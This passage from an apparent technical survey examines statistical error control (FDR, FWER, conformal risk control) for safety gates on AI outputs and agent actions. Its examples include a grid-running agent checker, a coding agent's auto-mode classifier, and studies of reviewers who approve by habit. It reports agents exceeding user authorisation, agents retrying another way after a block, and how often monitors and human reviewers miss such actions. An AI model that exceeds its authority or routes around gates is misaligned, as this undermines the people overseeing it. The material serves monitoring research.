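For the SDR, suppose there are 999 past outputs, a batch of 100 new outputs and a 5% limit. Sixty of the new outputs fall below the cut-off, and the past outputs below it had a total loss of 29. If the new output has a loss of 1, its e-value is 1,000/(29 + 1), or 33.3. The e-value required for release is 100/(0.05 × 60), also 33.3, so this cut-off exactly meets the 5% limit. With yes-or-no losses and a small change to the method, SCoRE selects the same outputs as conformal selection.

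Taking the smallest e-value makes the SDR version cautious, and in simulations it left much of its limit unused. To release more outputs while keeping the guarantee, Bai and Jin divide the e-values by a random number between 0 and 1. But two runs on the same data can then release different reports, and a hospital might struggle to explain to a patient why a radiologist's review of the scan depended on a random number.

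Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on three real tasks. The first was choosing among 906 drug candidates, where the loss was the estimated cost of pursuing an inactive one. The second was choosing which predictions of a patient's stay in intensive care to trust, where the loss was the squared error. The third was releasing radiology reports, with only 100 reports for calibration. In all three, the realised averages over 100 repetitions stayed close to or below the limits. This held in the drug test even though the new candidates differed from the calibration data in molecular weight and the method had to estimate the difference. In simulations, methods based on general concentration inequalities also met the limits but released far fewer outputs.

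### What the two limits permit

Bai and Jin recommend the MDR for a fixed risk budget and the SDR when only low-risk cases should be released. Two example gates show what each limit allows if every unsafe release has a loss of 1. The figures are long-run averages.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Released | 12 | 10,101 |
| Unsafe releases | 9 | 101 |
| Unsafe releases per proposal | 0.9% | 0.5% |
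| Unsafe share of releases | 75% | 1.0% |

Gate A meets a 1% limit on the MDR, but three-quarters of the reports it releases are unsafe, so a doctor could not safely trust any of them. Gate B meets a 1% limit on the SDR, which allows it to release up to 101 unsafe reports alongside its 10,000 safe ones. If the hospital processed ten times as many reports, the same limit would allow 1,010 unsafe ones.

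Limiting the MDR to α does not fix the total loss either, because it allows a loss of up to $\alpha m$ over $m$ proposals. To keep the total within a fixed budget, the designer must set α to the budget divided by $m$, as with CORA.

The SDR also permits individual high-risk releases. At a 1% limit, a gate can release 49 outputs with no risk and one with a 50% chance of being entirely wrong, because the average risk of the 50 is still 1%. A gate that treats every output as a batch of one loses the protection of the SDR altogether, because the two formulas are identical when $m = 1$ and "1% FDR" then means only 1% per proposal. This happens when an agent must finish one action before it can propose the next, unless its gate carries information from one decision to the next.

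Neither formula counts the unsafe outputs that the gate held back. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) accounts for them by limiting the miss rate.

### Can benefits offset the errors?

The best argument for FDR is that each release does some good. The previous section's comparison of a benefit $b$ per safe action with a harm $c$ per unsafe one also applies to a batch. With $R$ releases, $V$ of them bad, the batch does more good than harm if

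$$b(R-V) > cV, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{V}{R} < \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

The number of bad releases matters only as a share of all releases. If 1% of releases are bad, the batch is worthwhile as long as a bad release does less than 99 times as much harm as a good one does good. In that case, the benefits of Gate B's 10,000 good releases outweigh the harm from its 101 errors, and a limit on the total number of errors would stop the hospital from expanding a useful service.

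Whether the condition holds depends on the task. If a good draft saves a radiologist five minutes, 99 of them save about eight hours. That saving may well outweigh the harm from a wrong report that leads to an unnecessary follow-up scan, but the harm from a report that misses a lung tumour is far greater. To guard against missed tumours, the hospital would need a much lower limit on the share of bad reports, or a rule that a person reads every scan that might show a tumour.

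The argument depends on the bad share of all releases taken together, but FDR averages the share over batches, giving a small batch the same weight as a large one. Suppose a gate releases 10 good reports a day for nine days, then 1,000 reports on the tenth day, 100 of them bad. The bad share is zero on each of the first nine days and 10% on the tenth, so the daily average is 1%. But 100 of the 1,090 releases were bad, or 9.2%. If a bad report does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, these ten days did more harm than good, even though an FDR of 1% seemed low enough to prevent that. Bai and Jin note that the two measures converge as batches grow, but this relies on errors averaging out within a batch, which won't happen if a fault affects a whole day's reports.

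SCoRE makes limited use of benefits. The designer can assign each output a reward, and Bai and Jin derive the release order that earns the most reward within the limit. The gate should rank outputs by $l/r$ for the MDR and by $(l-\alpha)/r$ for the SDR, where $l$ is the expected loss and $r$ the expected reward. Under the SDR, an output with $l$ below $\alpha$ has a negative score, and releasing it allows the gate to release riskier ones. These rankings made little difference in the three real tasks. The reward never changes the limit, so a gate can meet the limit even if the harm exceeds the reward.

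Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, go further and certify a minimum benefit. They derive three bounds from one set of calibration data, all of which hold with high probability: an upper bound on the average loss of accepted outputs, a lower bound on the share of outputs the system accepts, and a lower bound on its usefulness. The second bound rules out a system that keeps its error share low by accepting almost nothing. Usefulness is the value of the accepted outputs minus a penalty for each one withheld. In their set-up, the value of an accepted output is never negative, so a harmful output can count as worthless but no worse. Their certificate therefore does not prove that benefits exceed harms, and a designer who needs that must compare the two directly.

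All of this assumes that one person's benefit can make up for another's harm. That assumption is defensible in radiology because no patient knows before the scan whose report will be wrong, and each gets a faster result in exchange for a small risk, so every patient could sensibly agree to the system. But this argument works only if the risk is similar for everyone. If 500 of Gate B's 10,101 released reports belong to patients with a rare lung disease, and 100 of the 101 errors are among them, their error rate is 20%, while everyone else's is about 0.01%. The overall share of errors is still 1%, but the patients with the rare disease have no reason to agree to the system.

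The defence fails completely when the people at risk get none of the benefit. An agent that sends 10,000 sales emails helps the seller, but if it attaches the wrong file to one, it exposes the personal data of customers who gain nothing from the other 9,999. The seller could compensate those customers from its profits, but that would offset only losses that money can repair, not a death or the exposure of data that strangers have already copied.

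### The share in a single batch

A hospital that releases one batch a day cares about that day's batch, but FDR is an average over many batches. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) point out in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that the bad share in one batch, called the false discovery proportion, can be well above the FDR. In the ten-day example, one day in ten can have a bad share of 10% even though the FDR is 1%. A share that high can't occur more often, because a non-negative quantity with an average of 1% reaches 10% at most a tenth of the time.

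False discovery exceedance is the probability that the bad share in a batch is above a chosen level γ. A designer might require that the share exceed 5% in at most one batch in a hundred. Setting γ to zero gives the family-wise error rate, because the share exceeds zero whenever there is at least one unsafe release. Raising γ gradually relaxes the requirement from allowing no unsafe releases to allowing a limited share of them.

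Song and colleagues compute an upper bound on the bad share in the current batch. They start with outlier detection, where the calibration data are all ordinary items and the null hypothesis is that a new item is ordinary too. A gate would calibrate on past unsafe actions and treat safe actions as the outliers. Under exchangeability, the p-values of the unsafe proposals depend only on how their scores rank among the calibration scores, so a computer can simulate their joint distribution without any other information about the data. The simulations give a curve $G(t)$ that, with a probability of 90%, say, is at least as high as the fraction of unsafe proposals with p-values at or below $t$, for every $t$ at once. If the gate releases $R(t)$ of $m$ proposals at threshold $t$, the bad share is then at most $mG(t)/R(t)$ with the same probability.

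The bound covers every threshold, so an operator can choose the threshold after looking at the batch. The ordinary FDR guarantee does not allow this. An operator who sees too few releases at 5% and switches to 10% no longer has a guarantee at either level.

The simple bound is loose when most proposals are safe, because it treats all $m$ as potentially unsafe. With 1,000 proposals and a threshold of 0.05, it allows for about 50 unsafe releases or more, even if only 20 proposals were unsafe. Song and colleagues tighten it by using the number of large p-values to compute an upper bound on the number of true nulls. They also extend the method to conformal selection, and in a test on drug-target binding strength, their curves were consistently above the true share. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 10% of cases, in which the whole batch could be bad.

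Other methods give a similar guarantee for the error rate over future cases instead of one batch. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which sets its threshold so that with high probability the error rate among accepted answers stays within the limit. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. A judge model reads the record of a run and rejects the run as a failure, releases it as a success or passes it to a person. The method certifies with 95% confidence that the error rate among the automatic decisions is within the limit.

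Such guarantees assume that runs are independent, but developers often let many agents try the same task, and these attempts tend to succeed or fail together. One collection of 520 runs on a computer terminal covered only 13 tasks, and the 40 attempts at each task carried about as much information as two independent runs. A standard certificate treats all 520 runs as independent. Gan and colleagues found that, on a collection of web tasks, this certificate approved automatic decisions for 98% of runs with a 20% limit on the error rate. When they redrew the set of tasks at random, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the draws instead of the guaranteed 5%.

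The remedy is to redraw whole tasks when setting the threshold as well. In simulations, the resulting certificate failed at most 1% of the time, but it is approximate and has no exact proof for small samples. Methods with an exact proof approved nothing on any of the seven collections.

The 98% also shows how easy a limit on the bad share can be to meet. These decisions were rejections, and an error meant discarding a successful run. Only 16% of the runs in that collection succeeded, so a judge that rejected every run without reading it would be wrong 16% of the time and meet the 20% limit. Gan and colleagues concentrate on rejections because their data support useful certificates there. For a safety gate, the dangerous error is a wrong release, and their results give much less support for letting a judge release agents' work without review.

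## When the false discovery rate is applied to alarms

A hospital that limits the share of its released reports that are bad treats every report as bad until there is evidence that it is good. Most monitoring software starts from the opposite null hypothesis, "this item is fine", so a low FDR means that few of its alarms are false. That saves reviewers' time but does not limit unsafe releases. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 20 unsafe ones, a gate that held one unsafe action and released the other 19 would have no false alarms, and a gate that never held anything would have an FDR of zero.

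Designers still have a practical reason to choose "safe" as the null. The calibration data for a p-value must be examples of the null, and safe actions are far easier to collect than unsafe ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports testing a coding agent's gate on 10,000 ordinary actions but only 52 real dangerous ones. With "unsafe" as the null, the 52 dangerous actions can't give a p-value below 1/53 (about 2%), whereas with "safe" as the null, the 10,000 ordinary actions allow p-values as low as 1/10,001.

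### Checking the claims of agents that run a power grid

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) applies FDR to the claims that three AI agents make while running a simulated electricity network. Every 15 minutes, a forecaster predicts the demand and renewable output at each of about 100 connection points, and an estimator works out the voltages. A dispatcher, which is a very small language model, then sets the batteries and decides how much wind and solar power to curtail. Each agent treats the earlier agents' outputs as facts. A numerical claim counts as a hallucination if it is wrong by more than a fixed tolerance, such as 1% of the nominal voltage. In the worst case, a unit or scale error in the dispatcher's message pushed the voltage to 6.7% above nominal, exceeding the 5% limit.

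GridAnchor compares the claims with each other, with meter readings and with a simplified physical model of the network, and gives each claim a suspicion score. It turns the score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of past claims of the same type that were correct. If 4 of 9,999 such claims scored at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. Bahi and Masrur calibrate six types of claim separately. When they pooled the types and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate ranged from 0.6% to 26% across types. With separate calibration, it ranged from 4.8% to 7.7%.

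At each step, GridAnchor applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all the claims, with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate (FDR). There are about 300 claims, so a claim flagged alone needs a p-value of about 1 in 3,000, while the weakest of 20 flagged claims needs only 1 in 150. Flagging every claim with a p-value of 0.1 or less would produce about 30 false flags every 15 minutes. When Bahi and Masrur tried this fixed cutoff, the FDR rose to 98%.

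If GridAnchor flags nothing, the dispatcher's action runs unchanged. Otherwise, GridAnchor replaces the suspicious inputs and queries the dispatcher again. If the new message still looks wrong, GridAnchor makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the predicted voltages within a safety margin.

The proof that this limits the FDR assumes that the claims being tested are independent, given the calibration data. Bahi and Masrur call this "an idealization", because the claims in one step describe the same physical network. They therefore also measured the error rates:

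| | Steps without an injected hallucination | Steps with one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims with p ≤ 0.05 | 5.07% | 16.74% |
| FDR, with a 10% limit | 10.7% | 46.8% |

Dependence between claims seems to have done little harm, since both rates in the first column are close to their targets. The second column shows a failure of exchangeability. A wrong claim disagrees with the correct claims around it and makes them look suspicious too, so those correct claims no longer resemble the ones in the calibration data. A method that allows any dependence, such as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values, would not fix this by itself, because the individual p-values are already too small.

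The FDR over all steps was 18.1%, but on steps with flags, an average of 85% of the flags were false. The figures differ because the FDR formula counts a step without flags as zero, and together they imply that only about one step in five had any flags. On steps where every claim is correct, the FDR equals the probability of raising any flag, so a 10% limit allows a false alarm on about ten of the day's 96 steps.

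These figures don't measure what GridAnchor misses. With its threshold set to flag 1% of sound messages, it caught 81.4% of the messages that contained an injected hallucination or an error that followed from one. A simple autoencoder, which learns what normal messages look like, caught 77.4%, and a check that recomputes each agent's output several times and knows the tolerances caught 86.2%. GridAnchor was weak at catching old messages sent again, because an outdated message can still be internally consistent. It also flagged only 27% of the forecaster's own demand errors, even at a threshold that flags 5% of correct claims, because an error at one connection point hardly affects the meters.

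Many of these misses were harmless. Of 257 hallucinations injected into the forecaster and the estimator, only 3 led to an unsafe action. Bahi and Masrur also ran the agents for 16 simulated days with different checks in place, and here the FDR is a poor guide to which check stopped the hallucinated actions:

| Check | Measured FDR (limit 10%) | Hallucinated actions that ran | Renewable energy curtailed |
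|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.7 | 30.1 MWh |
| Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector | 7.3% | 9.7 | 33.9 MWh |
| Autoencoder | 20.6% | 6.3 | 38.8 MWh |
| Simulation of the proposed action | 5.5% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 18.1% | 0 | 32.7 MWh |
| Safety filter on every action, no detector | – | 0 | 50.0 MWh |

The Isolation Forest kept within the 10% limit but let about ten hallucinated actions run, while GridAnchor exceeded the limit and let none run. A designer who chose by FDR alone would therefore have preferred the Isolation Forest, although the FDR figures come from a separate 52-day test and 16 days are too few to rank the detectors. The safety filter in the last row doesn't depend on detection. It corrects any action that would take the voltages out of range, but it wasted much more renewable energy.

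### Reports from an automated investigator

A limit on false alarms makes more sense when an alarm is a finding that someone will act on. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that look for patterns in another model's behaviour. The null hypothesis is that the model lacks the pattern. The tests covered mostly harmless patterns, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English or drawing cats of one colour too often.

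Without statistical control, most of the agents reported many patterns that weren't there. Madras and colleagues retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated an FDR of between 40% and 95% for most methods. One of the better methods was an "investigator" that keeps a research log and chooses its next queries based on earlier answers. The table gives average results per search for the investigator, with and without FDR control at 10%, and for DISCO, a new method that controls the FDR during the search.

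| | Patterns reported | Confirmed on retest | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text tasks** | | | |
| Investigator | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% |
| Investigator with FDR control | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | under 1% |
| **Image tasks** | | | |
| Investigator | 8.1 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator with FDR control | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% |

The confirmed counts are somewhat low because 100 queries can miss a small effect, and the FDR estimate is meant to correct for this. Control removed most of the false findings, but the investigator also lost about one true finding per search. Across all methods, true findings fell by 36% on average.

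Part of that loss comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance, because the e-values that the procedure requires grow with that number. If the agent might test up to 50 hypotheses and the limit is 10%, five findings need e-values of 100 each. If the agent tests only 20 hypotheses and could use that number instead, the five findings would need e-values of only 40 each.

Using the actual number of hypotheses is risky because it can depend on the results. An agent might stop proposing new hypotheses as soon as a false one looks promising. DISCO limits this risk by controlling what can influence the search. After each round of queries on a hypothesis, it turns the p-value into an e-value with the formula $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. With κ = 1/2, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, and two such rounds give 25. In the experiments, DISCO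 stopped testing a hypothesis when the product reached 50 or after three rounds. In one version, the agent that chooses hypotheses sees only which broad range each product falls in, not the model's answers. Madras and colleagues then correct the final threshold for the information the agent still sees.

DISCO found more true patterns than the investigator, but it also searches differently, so not all of the gain comes from the statistics. Even a list with no false findings can omit the most dangerous behaviour. Madras and colleagues note that nobody can list all of a model's real patterns, so the usual measure of how many of them a search finds is undefined. A developer can use a list of findings to decide what to fix, but it is weak evidence that the model has no other faults.

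### Adverse events in drug trials

Medical statisticians faced the same choice much earlier. A trial of a new drug may record several hundred kinds of adverse event, from headaches to heart attacks, and for each one the null hypothesis is that the drug makes no difference. De Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* that testing every event separately produces many false flags, while the Bonferroni correction tends to miss real side effects. Trials are also usually too small to settle questions about side effects, because their designers choose the number of patients to test whether the drug works.

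Mehrotra and Heyse, of the drug company Merck, proposed an FDR method in 2004 that groups events by body system. If a drug harms the liver, several liver-related events should become more common together, so a difference in one is more credible when the others also show a difference. The method applies an FDR adjustment twice, once across body systems and once to the events within each system. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, the original version needed simulations to keep the overall FDR within its limit, and a later version by Mehrotra and Adewale avoids them by applying the adjustment three times. Cavadino (2018) used the later version to look for medicines that cause birth defects, assuming that similar medicines tend to cause similar harm.

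The obvious objection is that a missed side effect can injure patients, while a false flag costs some further analysis. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose reviewing an alarm costs $c$, and missing a real problem costs $H$. If the alarm has a probability $r$ of being genuine, the review is worthwhile when $rH > c$, so the acceptable chance that the alarm is false is anything up to

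$$1 - \frac{c}{H}.$$

If a review costs $1 and the harm would cost $1,000, an alarm is worth reviewing even when it has a 99.8% chance of being false. Reviewing only alarms with at least a 90% chance of being genuine would make sense if a missed harm cost just 11% more than a review. A 10% limit on FDR is slightly less strict because it applies to the average, so strong alarms can offset weaker ones, but it is still far too strict for serious harm. Designers should accept a higher share of false alarms when the harm is more severe.

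FDR can still be reasonable in drug trials for two reasons. First, a flag there only starts an investigation, and de Abreu Nunes and colleagues say that analysts should not draw firm conclusions about safety from the flags or, by implication, from their absence. Second, Mehrotra and Heyse's method leaves out the rare spontaneous events, which experts must examine one by one. An equivalent rule for an AI agent would send every attempt to delete a production database to a person and use FDR only for routine actions. The objection to FDR remains, but so does the problem of unimportant alerts. Deshpande, Gogolak and Weiss Smith (2010), in *Data Mining in Drug Safety*, describe a continuing debate over the staff time that automated drug-safety alerts would take up when many of them have no clinical importance.

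### When unsafe actions are rare

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how often the agent proposes something unsafe. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks potentially damaging commands before they run. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The table applies these error rates to 100,000 actions, at two assumed rates of unsafe proposals.

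| | 1% unsafe | 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions held | 830 | 83 |
| Unsafe actions released | 170 | 17 |
| False alarms | 396 | 400 |
| False share of alarms | 32% | 83% |
| Unsafe share of released actions | 0.17% | 0.017% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. When the agent becomes ten times safer, the number of unsafe releases falls by 90%, but the false share of alarms rises from 32% to 83%. Reducing that share to 10% would mean raising only 9 false alarms per 100,000 actions instead of 400, and the gate would almost certainly have to release more of the unsafe actions to do so. A limit on the FDR of alarms therefore pushes a gate to become less sensitive as its agent improves.

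The classifier's first stage is a quick check that blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first blocked. If 0.1% of actions are dangerous, adding the second stage removes about 8,100 false alarms per 100,000 actions and releases about ten more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 false alarms removed. A false alarm usually leads to a single retry, because the agent sees the reason for the block and looks for another way. If a retry takes ten seconds, 780 of them take a little over two hours. Saving two hours is worth an occasional unwanted change to a test file, but not the loss of a production database. If 1% of actions are dangerous, the second stage avoids only 77 retries, or 13 minutes, for each additional dangerous action it releases.

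These results depend on the miss rate, which is uncertain. With 52 actions, a measured rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The rate also varies with the kind of danger. In the same report, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which it missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, or 81%. That is a second-hand account of a test built to be difficult, so it is weak evidence about normal use. But only 22 of the 49 alarms in that test were false, or 45%, which is a lower share than in the second column of the table, where the gate misses only 17%.

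### Reviewers who approve by habit

False alarms can also cause unsafe releases if reviewers stop paying attention. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. If 0.1% of those were unsafe, 99.9% of the requests were false alarms. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of the requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of the requests about individual commands, so they seem to look harder at plans than at individual commands.

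A controlled study by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them what the study measured. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

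Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. Developers may be more careful with their own files, but they would have to be far more careful to be an effective final safeguard when they see dozens of such requests.

This weakens any gate that holds actions for a person to review. In the second column of the table, the classifier held 83 of the 100 unsafe actions. If reviewers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands sent to them, they would stop about 11 of the 100 unsafe actions, and the other 89 would run. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because about one in six of these alarms would be genuine, while the testers saw almost only harmless requests. Auto mode mostly avoids the problem by returning blocked actions to the agent. It involves the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. At a false-alarm rate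 of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach 20 after about 5,000 safe actions.

Reviewer fatigue is the best argument for limiting the FDR of alarms, because a reviewer who expects most alarms to be genuine has a reason to read them. However, the study measured how attention changed with the number of requests and did not vary the share that were false. If reviewers tire because of the number of alarms, limiting the share of false ones won't protect them. A 10% FDR allows 1,000 alarms a day as long as about 900 are genuine, and a reviewer who has stopped reading by the fiftieth will approve many of those 900.

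## Judging a whole run by whether anything in it failed

A gate that judges each action separately and is rarely wrong can still release something unsafe in most long runs. Suppose each action in a run has a 0.1% chance of being an unsafe release, independently of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe release in $m$ actions is $1-0.999^m$, which is 4.9% for 50 actions and 63% for 1,000. If one unsafe release can ruin a run, the designer should treat the run as the family and limit its family-wise error rate (FWER).

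Errors in the same run are rarely independent, because one misunderstanding can cause errors in many later actions. If a run has 50 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.1% if the errors always occur together and 5% if no run has more than one. The per-action rate alone doesn't determine where in that range a gate falls.

Even knowing how often each step fails and how often each pair of steps fails together isn't enough to determine how often a run contains a failure. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves this with two three-step processes. In both, each step fails half the time and each pair of steps fails together 27% of the time, yet at least one step fails in 73% of the runs of one process and 96% of the runs of the other. A designer must therefore either assume the worst-case dependence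 between steps or measure the error rate on whole runs.

### Splitting the limit between actions

The Bonferroni correction assumes the worst. It divides the limit α for the run equally, so that each of the $m$ actions has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of being an unsafe release. If $V$ is the number of unsafe releases in the run, then

$$P(V \ge 1) \;\le\; E[V] \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} P(\text{action } j \text{ is an unsafe release}) \;\le\; m\cdot\frac{\alpha}{m} \;=\; \alpha.$$

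The equality in the middle holds under any dependence, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The same line shows that the correction limits the expected number of errors as well as the FWER. A designer who cares mainly about the expected number can set α above 1, as *Control of the mean number of false discoveries* (2007) points out. For example, setting α to 2 for 1,000 payments allows two mistaken payments on average and gives each payment an error limit of 0.2%.

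This correction sets a very strict limit on each action. A 1% limit over 50 actions leaves 0.02% for each, which requires at least 4,999 past actions by the same arithmetic as for CORA. Assuming independence would raise the limit per action only to 0.0201%. The correction is much stricter than necessary mainly when errors cluster in the same runs, because the true FWER is then well below α.

Holm's method can approve more actions than a Bonferroni correction when many of them are clearly safe. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With $\alpha$ = 1% and 50 actions, 45 of which have p-values near zero, the limit for the 46th is 0.2%, compared with 0.02% under Bonferroni.

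Holm's method keeps the chance of releasing any unsafe action to at most α. Suppose $m_0$ of the actions are unsafe. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance that any of them has a p-value of $\alpha/m_0$ or less is at most α. If none does, the method releases none of them. When it reaches the first unsafe action, at least $m_0$ actions are still on the list, so the limit is at most $\alpha/m_0$ and the action fails the test. *Multiple testing* (2026) adds that Holm's method, like Bonferroni's, is conservative when the p-values have strong positive dependence.

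Holm's method suits a batch of reports better than a run, because it needs every p-value before it releases anything, and an agent's second action usually depends on the result of its first. It also needs p-values calibrated on unsafe actions alone. If the calibration data also include safe actions, and unsafe ones are rare, every p-value is small and the looser limits late in the list could release all the unsafe actions. Holm's method also doesn't keep the expected number of errors below α.

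If a run can survive a few errors, a designer can relax the criterion. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano, 2005) shows how to limit the probability of $k$ or more errors, which allows each of $m$ tests a level of $k\alpha/m$. This fits the earlier example of three backups, where only the loss of all three destroys the data. A 1% limit on the probability of three or more unsafe deletions in 50 actions allows 0.06% per action, three times as much as Bonferroni.

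### Several checks on the same run

The same arithmetic applies when a gate checks one run repeatedly. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) places a gate after each of the first six rounds of a task. Each gate reads the model's internal activations and aborts the run if failure looks likely. The gates are meant to save computing, so the paper limits one kind of false alarm, stopping a run that would have succeeded.

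Two gates that each pass 98% of successful runs together pass 98% if they stop the same runs and 96% if they stop different ones. Adding up the error rates gives the 96%, a lower bound that always holds, but Ruan and colleagues call this approach "overly conservative". They compared three ways to divide the permitted errors among the gates while aiming to keep 90% of successful runs. Across six combinations of model and task environment, an equal split saved between 0% and 8.3% of the generated text, the best single gate saved between 2.8% and 40.1%, and a search over unequal splits saved between 24.7% and 60.2%. The equal split also did badly because each gate's rate had to be established with 95% confidence from only the few successful runs that were still going.

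Searching for the best split can overfit. In one set-up, even with a safety margin of two percentage points, the chosen gates fell below their target in 1 to 4 of 20 random partitions of the data. The remedy is to freeze the gates and test them together on new runs, which accounts for any overlap in their errors. Even if the gates stop no successful runs in this test, it takes at least 149 successful runs to show with 95% confidence that the gates keep at least 98% of them, and at least 299 to show that they keep at least 99%.

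Li found a similar advantage when testing a two-step system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. A step fails if its list of candidates doesn't include the right answer. With a 10% limit split equally between the steps, about 7.3% of runs failed at one step or the other. Counting failed runs directly gave a bound 13.7% lower than Bonferroni's when the sample was large enough, but a worse bound when the sample was small.

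Overlap between checks lets more harmful runs through. A harmful run gets through only if every check misses it, so two checks that each miss 10% of harmful runs together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same runs. A designer who adds checks to stop harm therefore wants them to miss different harmful runs, even though this stops more good runs by mistake.

### ToolChain-CRC

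Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, measure failure on whole runs from the start. Their method is for agents that look up documents, call tools and then write an answer. Each step gets a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, such as one minus the search system's confidence in the document it found. The score for a run of $T$ steps is

$$S^{\text{run}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{T}(1-S_j).$$

One step with a score of 0.6 gives the run a score of at least 0.6, and 50 steps with scores of 0.02 give it 0.64. If each step's score were its probability of failing, and failures were independent, the run's score would be the probability of at least one failure. The guarantee doesn't require either assumption, and a poor score only makes the gate less able to tell good runs from bad ones.

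The calibration runs also need labels, which can come from human auditors or automatic checks. With yes-or-no labels, a run fails if any of its steps failed. The loss is 1 if the gate accepts a failed run and 0 otherwise. The average loss is the probability that a run fails and the gate accepts it, which is the FWER with the run as the family.

Opoku and Banahene then pick the threshold by CORA's rule, replacing its count of harmful actions with a count of failed runs that the gate would have accepted. If the past runs and the next one are exchangeable, the average loss is at most α. The proof works by shuffling complete runs and uses only each run's loss at a given threshold. It therefore still holds when one error in a run causes another, such as when a bad document leads to a wrong tool call and then a wrong answer.

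Judging each run as a whole removes the doubtful assumption that steps from the same run are exchangeable with steps from any other. It doesn't save much data, because a 1% limit needs at least 99 past runs, and 99 runs of 50 actions contain 4,950 actions, almost as many as Bonferroni needs. The runs must still be exchangeable with each other, which is doubtful if many of them are attempts at the same few tasks.

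### What run-level calibration caught

Opoku and Banahene tested the method on SQuAD, a public collection of questions paired with passages that contain the answers. In one experiment, a search system picks one of several passages, and the run fails if that passage doesn't support the answer. A second experiment, which they call a live-agent benchmark, adds a counting tool and a step that decides which tasks need it. In both, the test questions are harder than the calibration questions, with more misleading passages. The target was 8%, and the table gives the share of all test runs that failed and were accepted.

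| What the gate was calibrated on | SQuAD search: failed and accepted | SQuAD search: interventions | Live agent: failed and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 31.7% | 45.1% | 35.5% |
| Search step only | 0.1% | 74.4% | 14.5% |
| Whole run, fixed threshold | about 0% | 68.4% | 22.9% |
| Whole run, adjusted for change (ToolChain-CRC) | about 0% | 68.6% | 5.5% |

An answer can sound confident even when the passage behind it is wrong, so a gate that scores only the answer misses the earlier failure. The results of about 0% are less impressive than they look, because the risk score and the label in that experiment both record whether the passage supports the answer. A deployed gate would not have the correct passage to compare against.

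In the live-agent benchmark, the fixed run-level threshold missed its 8% target by a wide margin because the tasks had changed. ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones and becomes stricter when few calibration runs do. It met the target but intervened on 86.4% of the harder tasks, compared with 56.4% for the gate that scored only the answer.

Most of those interventions were justified. Per 100 tasks, the answer-only gate accepted 43.6 runs, including 35.5 that had failed, while ToolChain-CRC accepted 13.6, including 5.5 that had failed. Each gate accepted about 8.1 sound runs, so ToolChain-CRC's 30 additional interventions seem to have stopped only failed ones. There were few sound runs to accept, since the search step alone failed on 91.4% of these tasks. But about 40% of the runs that ToolChain-CRC accepted had failed. The 8% limit permits this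 because it is a share of all runs rather than of accepted runs, just as CORA's limit is a share of all proposals.

The theory gives little assurance once tasks change. Opoku and Banahene prove a bound that adds a term for the difference between old and new runs. On another benchmark with changed tasks, their estimated margin for this difference and for limited data had a median of 67.5 percentage points. The observed rate there was only 0.3%, with interventions on 97.7% of runs. The experiments are weak evidence about long runs by modern agents, because none used a commercial language model and the live agent's tools were simple fixed programs.

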